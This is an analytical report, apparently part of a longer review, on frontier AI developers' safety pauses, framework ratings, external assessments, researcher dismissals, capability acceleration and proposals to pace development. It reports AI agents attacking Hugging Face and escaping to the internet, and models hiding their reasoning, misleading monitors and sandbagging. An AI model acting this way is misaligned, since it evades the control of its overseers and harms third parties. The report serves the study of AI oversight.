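Most of OpenAI's interruptions were prompted by something other than a capability threshold. In another case in the table, OpenAI paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* explains that limited staff use had exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. The company turned those failures into new tests and added closer monitoring before restoring limited access.

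| Interruption | Trigger | Did a written threshold require it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-week training pause | Attack on Hugging Face | Probably not |
| Slower work on Astra | Possible Critical rating | Yes |
| September pause | Escape to the internet | Arguably, if the models were Critical |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results on alignment tests | No |
| Access to the long-running model paused | Failures in internal use | Apparently not |

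Five cases from one company are too few for a firm conclusion, but they suggest that thresholds work better for deciding which safeguards to add than for deciding when to stop. Two earlier cases fit this pattern. In 2025, when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached a threshold, it activated stronger protections and released the model. The Next Web reported that OpenAI tightened its controls in June 2026 as its models neared its top threshold for biology.

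One argument for basing pauses on incidents is that an escape is direct evidence that a safeguard has failed, while a capability score only suggests that a failure would be dangerous. But the frameworks exist to prevent harms that a company can't undo, and pausing after one of those would be too late. The July attack and the September escape were useful warnings because neither caused a disaster. OpenAI can't rely on the next failure being as mild, and it expects to "hit pause" again.

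Publicity also makes OpenAI's motive harder to judge. Continuing as usual after an attack on another company would have damaged OpenAI's reputation and invited regulation, so it may have paused partly out of self-interest. A company gives stronger evidence that safety is a priority when it stops work over a problem nobody else knows about. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest to this, although customers would have noticed the model's faults soon after release.

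The evidence that competitors gained is thin. Mowshowitz thought the loss of GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic in a strong position with Claude Opus 5.5, and argued that Anthropic could therefore hold back its next large models. OpenAI regarded its pause as a competitive setback. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for roughly 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, going by its own count for September. It still released GPT-6 Astra during that period and another version by November. Nobody has published an estimate of the customers or revenue it lost.

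These are all cases that companies chose, or felt obliged, to disclose. A developer may have quietly cancelled a dangerous model and received no credit for it, or carried on after an incident that never became public. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. After July, OpenAI reviewed what its agents had been doing and informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity. A developer that hasn't done such a review might have as many incidents without knowing about them.

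## Ratings, audits and testimony from employees

Almost everything the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. Outsiders have tried to check the companies' accounts by grading what they publish and, occasionally, by working inside the companies. Some employees have also spoken up, and a few lost their jobs as a result.

### Two scorecards

The research non-profit SaferAI produced the most detailed grading of the policies themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths. They gave each company a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with supporting quotations and their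 reasons. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" lowered a company's score relative to firm commitments such as "we will".

Four areas count equally: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Within each area, the criteria have different weights. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median score was 18%.

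A company that adopted the best of the twelve companies' provisions for each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median. This is a good argument against any company's claim that a stronger framework is impractical, but not a conclusive one. Some of the best provisions come from companies that don't build the most advanced models and may find such promises easier to make. G42, for example, commits to a yearly external audit of its compliance.

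Copying one another's best provisions would help companies most with governance, where those provisions together earn 75%, and least with analysing risk, where they earn 28%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and none scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of danger not already on its list.

Some of these scores are out of date. Even the latest version of the study, from March 2026, grades version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten. Google, Meta and xAI have also revised or replaced their frameworks. Anthropic would probably lose points for dropping its promise to pause and gain some for its new Risk Reports, but nobody can tell the net effect without regrading the policy.

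The Future of Life Institute grades companies' conduct as well as their documents in its AI Safety Index. The summer 2026 edition, from July, was the latest on the institute's website in early December. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to rules for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected the evidence, and seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

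| Developer | SaferAI's framework score | Safety Index, summer 2026 | Safety Index, winter 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C (2.28) | C+ |
| G42 | 24% | | |
| Meta | 21% | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C (2.01) | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | | |
| Amazon | 18% | | |
| xAI | 16% | F (0.65) | D |
| Nvidia | 16% | | |
| Magic | 11% | | |
| Naver | 10% | | |
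| Cohere | 8% | | |
| Z.ai | | D- (0.88) | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | | D- (0.87) | D- |
| DeepSeek | | F (0.47) | D |
| Mistral | | F (0.33) | |

Letter grades make small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02. The institute doesn't say how many experts graded each domain, but if there were four, OpenAI would have got its C+ back if two of them had each raised one grade from C to C+.

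Six of the nine companies failed on existential safety, which means preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI did best, with a D+ each. The previous edition's results were similar. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found this "kind of jarring", since many of the companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

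### What the scores leave out

Both rankings depend on how their areas are weighted. If SaferAI had left governance out and counted the other three areas equally, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and G42 would fall from third place to fifth. SaferAI also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework. That is a reason to read the published explanation of G42's score, though it doesn't make the score wrong.

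The choice of standard affects scores even more. In an earlier scorecard, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies with 42 policies that the British government had recommended, and the best company met 82% of them. The top score in SaferAI's ratings was 34% because SaferAI compared companies with industries that have had decades to develop their methods, not because the companies had become less careful. SaferAI calls its own standard aspirational.

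A good score for a promise also doesn't show that the company will keep it. Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, and took them at face value. They note that xAI had committed to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document where a developer would normally report them. Conversely, a company with careful staff but a thin framework would score badly.

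The Future of Life Institute uses more kinds of evidence, but it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume that their official reports are true. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and put OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because of its work with external testers. The following month, models that OpenAI was testing without adequate monitoring broke into Hugging Face. The panel did recommend that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before using models widely inside the company.

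The institute also campaigns on AI, and some indicators reflect its priorities. One of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Another is whether the company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that call and still take great care with its models. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much either indicator affected the result.

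Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open-weight models, which rules out some safeguards, but any developer can publish a framework, and Mistral had promised in Seoul to do so. Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer the survey. Tegmark says the institute contacted Mistral many times.

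Repeated editions of a rating are most useful for showing change. The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping pledges to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting alternative. Readers can check the panel's finding against the companies' policy texts without relying on how any rater weights its scores.

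### Reviews on the company's terms

Outside reviewers who are given access to a company can see things it doesn't publish, but the company usually decides what to show them and often what they may say about it. All twelve frameworks that SaferAI rated scored 0% on its criterion for letting outside evaluators report without interference.

METR's review of OpenAI's work on its gpt-oss models is typical of the older arrangement. METR (2025) examined how OpenAI had retrained the larger model to be dangerous, and made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group. The review's scope was deliberately narrow. METR stated at the top of its published account that it had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had to send the text to OpenAI for approval. This disclosure helps, but readers still can't know what METR would have written without the agreement.

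Outside reviewers have also examined Anthropic's risk assessments, and they don't always simply approve them. MCNAIR, for example, asked for more human trials.

Time can limit a review as much as access does. After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site over three visits. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the attack involved more than 17,000 individual actions. To read them all in six days, the three investigators would each have had to read more than 900 a day.

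They therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. The investigation still gave the public its best independent account of the attack. But if incidents keep growing, human reviewers will have to rely more on the kind of system they are investigating.

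### OpenAI's November agreements

OpenAI's four agreements of 16 November 2026 go further than these earlier reviews. The terms below come from the companies' announcements, as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them on thezvi:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
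| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal computations during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some published |

Apollo's right to publish improves on METR's 2025 terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects those conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

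The assessors' access is still well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may talk to, and the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In October METR wrote that outside researchers should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's first assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. A broader review of monitoring still depends on the two organizations agreeing on its scope.

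An employee can come across a problem that nobody was looking for. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the July test that led to the attack, because it thought other work was riskier. An assessor whose scope followed OpenAI's view of the risks would probably not have examined that test either.

Mowshowitz makes a possibly more serious criticism, that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies. Apollo may discover that a model can deceive its monitors, which would be very useful to know. But an auditor would also ask whether OpenAI ran the tests it promised on time and acted on the results.

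OpenAI says it must balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the field has no settled rules yet for embedded assessments. These points are fair, since each extra person with access to unreleased models adds a risk of leaks, but they were equally true when Altman made the promise in September. Mother Jones argues that in an independent investigation, OpenAI would not set the limits or give each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not a neutral party.

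Financial ties between AI developers and outside evaluators are another concern. A tie doesn't make an evaluator's finding wrong, but readers should know about it. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Future of Life Institute now asks companies about any financial or governance ties with each outside evaluator.

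### Checks that a company can't design

So far, the law does little to guarantee such inspections. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but doesn't require it to hire any. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under the White House Accord. But the accord is voluntary, so it would give the assessors no legal right to continue if OpenAI ended the November agreements early.

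State attorneys general have more power over OpenAI than over most developers because they negotiated safety commitments with it when it restructured. The coalition Not For Private Gain says these commitments cover the kind of decisions that led to the July attack, such as whether to supervise the test of an unreleased model and how soon to resume testing afterwards. It also says that OpenAI's non-profit kept full control of such decisions and is ultimately responsible for them.

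In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A court may reject these allegations, but if the case proceeds, the state can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. None of the four assessors has these powers, so the lawsuit may reveal more than their reports.

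### Three dismissals

Employees know things that assessors don't. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job", he added. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing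 any of the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI denies that it fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It says an investigation confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation.

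Both accounts could be partly true. Someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell it more than the rules allow, and a company can enforce a rule more strictly against people it finds troublesome. OpenAI's public statements didn't identify the information, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism. Before the dismissals, Balesni had publicly put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. This slightly supports OpenAI's account, though it is equally consistent with OpenAI having lost patience with such criticism.

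Whoever is right, the dismissals may make the November assessments harder. Apollo relies partly on conversations with OpenAI's staff, who have seen the company dismiss colleagues after work with outside investigators. The three dismissed employees asked the board's Safety and Security Committee to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. After the November announcement, all three said the company was walking back Altman's promise. They have a grievance, but they also know from experience what METR needed during the July investigation.

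### Who speaks and who stays silent

KJZZ also reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who gave dire warnings about where the technology was heading. People who give up a salary over safety, or risk it by criticising their employer by name, probably mean what they say. Their forecasts could still be wrong, and many colleagues with similar information have stayed.

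The silence of other employees is hard to interpret. Wang guessed that the 1,386 people who signed a petition on the pace of AI development, herself included, made up 8% to 10% of staff at frontier companies. The rest may disagree with it, not have heard of it, or fear for their careers. Contracts can also keep people quiet. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement despite having a reasonable written whistleblowing policy. Until May 2024, OpenAI had clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed it to revoke stock options it had already granted.

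Anonymity lets more people talk but makes their claims harder to check. In November, Axios cited unnamed sources who said employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were worried about the companies' most advanced unreleased models. According to Business Standard's summary of the report, some staff doubted that their companies could release these models safely. Some wanted to restrict access, and others questioned whether to train more capable models before safety methods improved. The sources said that some models had shown signs of hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations that satisfied human monitors.

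Readers can't tell from these anonymous accounts how many employees are worried, or whether they work on the models concerned. The sources' motives are also unclear. They may want to warn the public or win an internal argument, and a rumour that a model is too powerful to release can also excite investors. The claim about hidden reasoning is the most credible, because OpenAI's sandbagging tests of GPT-6 Astra offer some support for it. But those tests show only that a model can hide its reasoning when told to. The sources appear to describe models that do it unprompted, which would be much more worrying.

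### Computing power for safety

A company's spending on safety would be stronger evidence of its priorities than its statements, but outsiders can see little of that spending. The Future of Life Institute couldn't assess spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. It also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had helped lead that work, said after leaving in 2024 that the company had not kept its commitment. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Altman then reaffirmed a pledge of at least 20% of OpenAI's computing resources for safety measures.

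The two versions differ in size and scope. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. Altman's later version grows with the company, but "safety measures" is much broader than research on controlling superhuman AI and could include the filters and monitors that OpenAI needs to run its products. The monitoring it introduced in the summer of 2026 adds computation equal to about 20% of whatever it covers. If it covered everything, it would use 20 of every 120 units, or about 17%. OpenAI could then come close to meeting the later pledge without devoting any computing power to alignment research.

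## Safeguards measured against the speed of capability gains

A company can spend heavily on safety and still fall behind if its models gain dangerous abilities faster than its staff can build protections. To tell whether this is happening, one must compare the rate of capability growth with the time between capability thresholds, the time the company needs to build the safeguards for each threshold, and the time between its public risk reports. The answer can depend on which comparison is used, because a developer could publish every report on schedule while its security work runs years late.

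### How fast models improve

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can be before a model fails at it half the time. In January 2026, it recalculated the trend with a new set of tasks and found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old tasks (METR, 2026). When it used only data since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days. Later estimates of the doubling time, from UK AISI and Anthropic among others, are about four months.

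Part of the apparent speed-up came from a change in the tasks. The new set lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR also calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models reached that limit in spring 2026. The measure therefore can't show whether progress has sped up since then.

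Small differences in the doubling time matter a great deal, because the growth compounds. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days:

| Doubling time | Growth in 3 months | In 6 months | In a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 165 days | 1.5 times | 2.2 times | 4.6 times |
| 131 days | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 6.9 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
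| 89 days | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Suppose it assesses a model with an eight-hour time horizon, and the horizon doubles every four months. The best model would have a horizon of about 13 hours after three months and about 23 hours after six. The latter is beyond what METR can measure reliably.

Anthropic must write a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, so the gap matters most for unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026.

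Outside review takes more time. On 8 May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR thought the staff survey behind that conclusion provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. More than two months had passed since the report, long enough for the time horizon to grow by about half if it doubles every four months.

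UK AISI estimated in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Its results by May 2026 were above that trend. OpenAI's scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Because these scores can't exceed 100%, they can't keep rising at that rate and don't give a usable doubling time.

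Gains look less dramatic on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score has risen fairly steadily since 2024, by about 14 or 15 points a year.

### The acceleration inside Anthropic

A public index can miss an acceleration that shows up first in unreleased models. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had a rare chance to look for one, using internal data from Anthropic and interviews with about 15 of its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, gives METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the estimate was 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

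The estimate depends considerably on the unreleased models. Anthropic reported 1.7 when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got a higher figure by including newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in pace.

The estimate is fragile, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The index covers tasks with easily checked answers, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also suspects that progress was unusually slow in the period it used for comparison.

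Outsiders can't resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His reason is sensible, but the public has to take the most important measurement of speed largely on METR's word.

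### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Until November, the best evidence against a runaway acceleration was that no one had found AI doubling the rate of progress at Anthropic. In the public version of an August report, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the same document that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

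The number matters because a doubling caused by AI is one way to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and the company's remaining duties to delay apply only to models above that threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

METR's estimates don't settle whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would run at 1.18 times the old pace. AI would therefore multiply the pace by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18), which is less than double. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.1.

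AI was already helping somewhat before October 2025, so its full effect is probably larger than this calculation suggests. But since July the policy has also required progress to reach double the fastest sustained rate ever seen without significant help from AI, which would be harder to show if the comparison period was slow. Cotra's reading is therefore plausible but not proven. In November McCandlish promised an analysis of where Anthropic stands against its policy, but the company does not appear to have published it by early December.

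### How fast protections arrive

The record for safeguards is a set of dates, with no single rate of growth:

| Interval | From | To | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's first High model in cyber to its first Critical one | 5 February 2026 | 1 September 2026 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's first warning about Astra to its release | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 27 days |
| OpenAI's first framework to the release of a Critical model with safeguards | December 2023 | September 2026 | 33 months |
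| Anthropic's first policy to active ASL-3 protections | September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months |
| Versions 3.0 to 3.4 of Anthropic's policy | 24 February 2026 | 8 July 2026 | 134 days |

At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have more than tripled between OpenAI's first High rating in cyber and its first Critical one. The company had known for much longer that it might need stronger safeguards, but it introduced many specific ones late. It began to require monitoring of every use of Astra with tools only after it concluded that the model might be Critical. Anthropic was slow to put its ASL-3 filters into use. In October 2024, 13 months after its first policy, it described them as still under development, and it activated them seven months later.

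A company can finish filters and monitors in months, but protecting model weights against the most capable state agencies could take years. If it took two years and models' time horizon kept doubling every four months, the horizon would grow 64-fold in the meantime. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but developers would have to start such work well before they knew which model would need it.

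The policies have changed quickly. Anthropic kept its first version for almost 13 months, but in 2026 it revised its policy four times, at an average of less than five weeks apart. OpenAI has moved more slowly. It announced a rewrite in August and had apparently not published it more than three months later.

### Why twice the horizon doesn't mean twice the danger

Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work, and that a newer model has a 5% chance. If the mistakes are independent, the 50% time horizon roughly doubles, from 6.6 hours to 13.5. The effect on any particular task depends heavily on its length:

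| Length of task | Older model succeeds | Newer model succeeds | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 90% | 95% | 1.06 |
| 10 hours | 35% | 60% | 1.7 |
| 50 hours | 0.5% | 7.7% | 15 |

The same doubling makes almost no difference to an attacker who needs an hour of help, but it greatly improves the chances of one who needs a week. So the danger could grow much more slowly or much more quickly than the horizon.

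Real attacks include steps that no software task resembles, such as obtaining restricted materials. Time horizons help a developer judge how often to repeat its tests, but the developer still has to test for the dangerous ability itself.

### How much time restrictions buy

Limits on a closed model stop delaying misuse once someone publishes an equally capable open-weight one. Epoch puts open-weight models about four months behind the best closed models, and UK AISI puts them four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, so by AISI's estimate an open-weight model as good at hacking would appear between early January and early April 2027. Until then, defenders with vetted access could look for flaws with little competition from attackers.

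That estimate assumes that future lags will resemble past ones. Developers who tune their models for popular tests can look closer to the frontier than they are, so defenders may have more time than estimated. An open developer might also filter its training data or decide not to publish a dangerous model. But Astra already had most of its abilities when OpenAI first tested it in early August, so counting from the release may overstate the remaining time by a month. If someone stole the weights, the head start would end immediately.

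The estimate is least useful in biology. Epoch's lag is for general ability, and no one has established which score on a biology test marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.

### Evidence that safeguards can keep up

Higher test scores take time to affect the world, and businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its scores have risen. A similar gap seems to exist even inside Anthropic, where employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, while the company's rate of progress roughly doubled. METR considered those ratings very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up everything the work depends on.

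A cyberattack or a biological attack might need only one determined group, so it could cause serious harm before safeguards catch up. Safeguards would probably have time to catch up if the harm required millions of people to change how they work, as may be the case for some economic harms.

Safeguards sometimes improve faster than models do, which is a better reason for optimism. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, and its experts needed more than 40 times as long to find a biological jailbreak for the later one. If models' time horizon doubles every four months, it grows less than threefold in that period. But a comparison of two models doesn't establish a trend, and OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning worked much less well on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol when both were hiding deliberate mistakes.

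OpenAI hopes to strengthen safeguards as models become more capable. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced that OpenAI was extending vetted access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and offering them GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model with looser limits on security work. OpenAI also expects models to do most security work soon, including defence against other models. This could help defences keep up with attacks, because better attacking models would come with better defending models. It would also require OpenAI to trust the defending models, which may share the faults of the models they guard against.

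### Calls to slow down

The alternative to developing safeguards faster is to slow capability gains, which staff at the frontier companies asked for in their petition, *Pacing the Frontier*. In August there was no formal agreement to slow down, as Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*. However, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had proposed a body to set standards and test models across the industry.

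Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), giving two reasons. First, since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

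He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He believed an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities for that extra time: better day-to-day operations (such as monitoring and sandboxes), alignment, research into what happens inside models, and testing. Instead of an open-ended pause, he preferred checkpoints where a model that reached a set level of ability could advance only with evidence of specific safety properties.

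The plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, which Anthropic promised to do on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because competition law may stand in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The main difficulty with these agreements is secret cheating.

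OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it. Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and the White House Accord that followed in late September is voluntary. The US and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which covers a small part of the third step.

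Support in principle didn't produce an industry-wide slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic's own progress in October was about twice its earlier pace, after its chief executive had asked everyone to slow down. He was asking for coordination and thought that progress would still seem fast, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy, but it does show that an appeal changes little by itself.

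### Delays and waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November. He still called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, but proposed five elements for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and safety requirements that rise with capability. The assessments would cover the start of training and internal use as well as release, which would close much of the gap between reports. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that a qualified agency would set the capability thresholds and that Amodei proposed no values for them.

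Anthropic also took steps alone. It postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research runs continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a pause after an attack would be.

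Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. By his figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead if Chinese developers didn't slow down too. Open-weight models would also lag closed ones by less if their developers kept going while closed developers waited, which would reduce the time gained by restrictions.

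Anthropic is also testing a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that human researchers would study the new model during this time, and that Anthropic could still use it for safety and security work if it judged the model safe to use internally. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it.

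Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that self-improvement, once it takes off, might reach a critical level after only six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, hardly enough time for a society to respond.

Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training about six weeks apart. At that rate, a two-week wait lets each new model help with capability research for about four weeks before its successor is ready. With a 60-day wait, the successor would finish training before the wait ended, so Anthropic would always be doing this research with a model at least one generation behind its newest. That would weaken but not end the feedback loop that worries Amodei, because older models can also speed up research.

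Critics disagree about whether the law would do too much or too little. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan depends entirely on a regulator whom nobody oversees, and that large companies would write rules to protect themselves. Amodei would apply the rules only to frontier developers, leave states free to go further, and keep companies liable for harm even if they comply. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on state laws and liability, but objects that Anthropic speeds up the whole field by racing to stay in front, and that the safety practices it hopes others will copy are still far from adequate.

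Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that US senators made new calls for action in late November, but Congress had passed no limit on the speed of AI development by early December. Anthropic describes its measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and says it will extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January.
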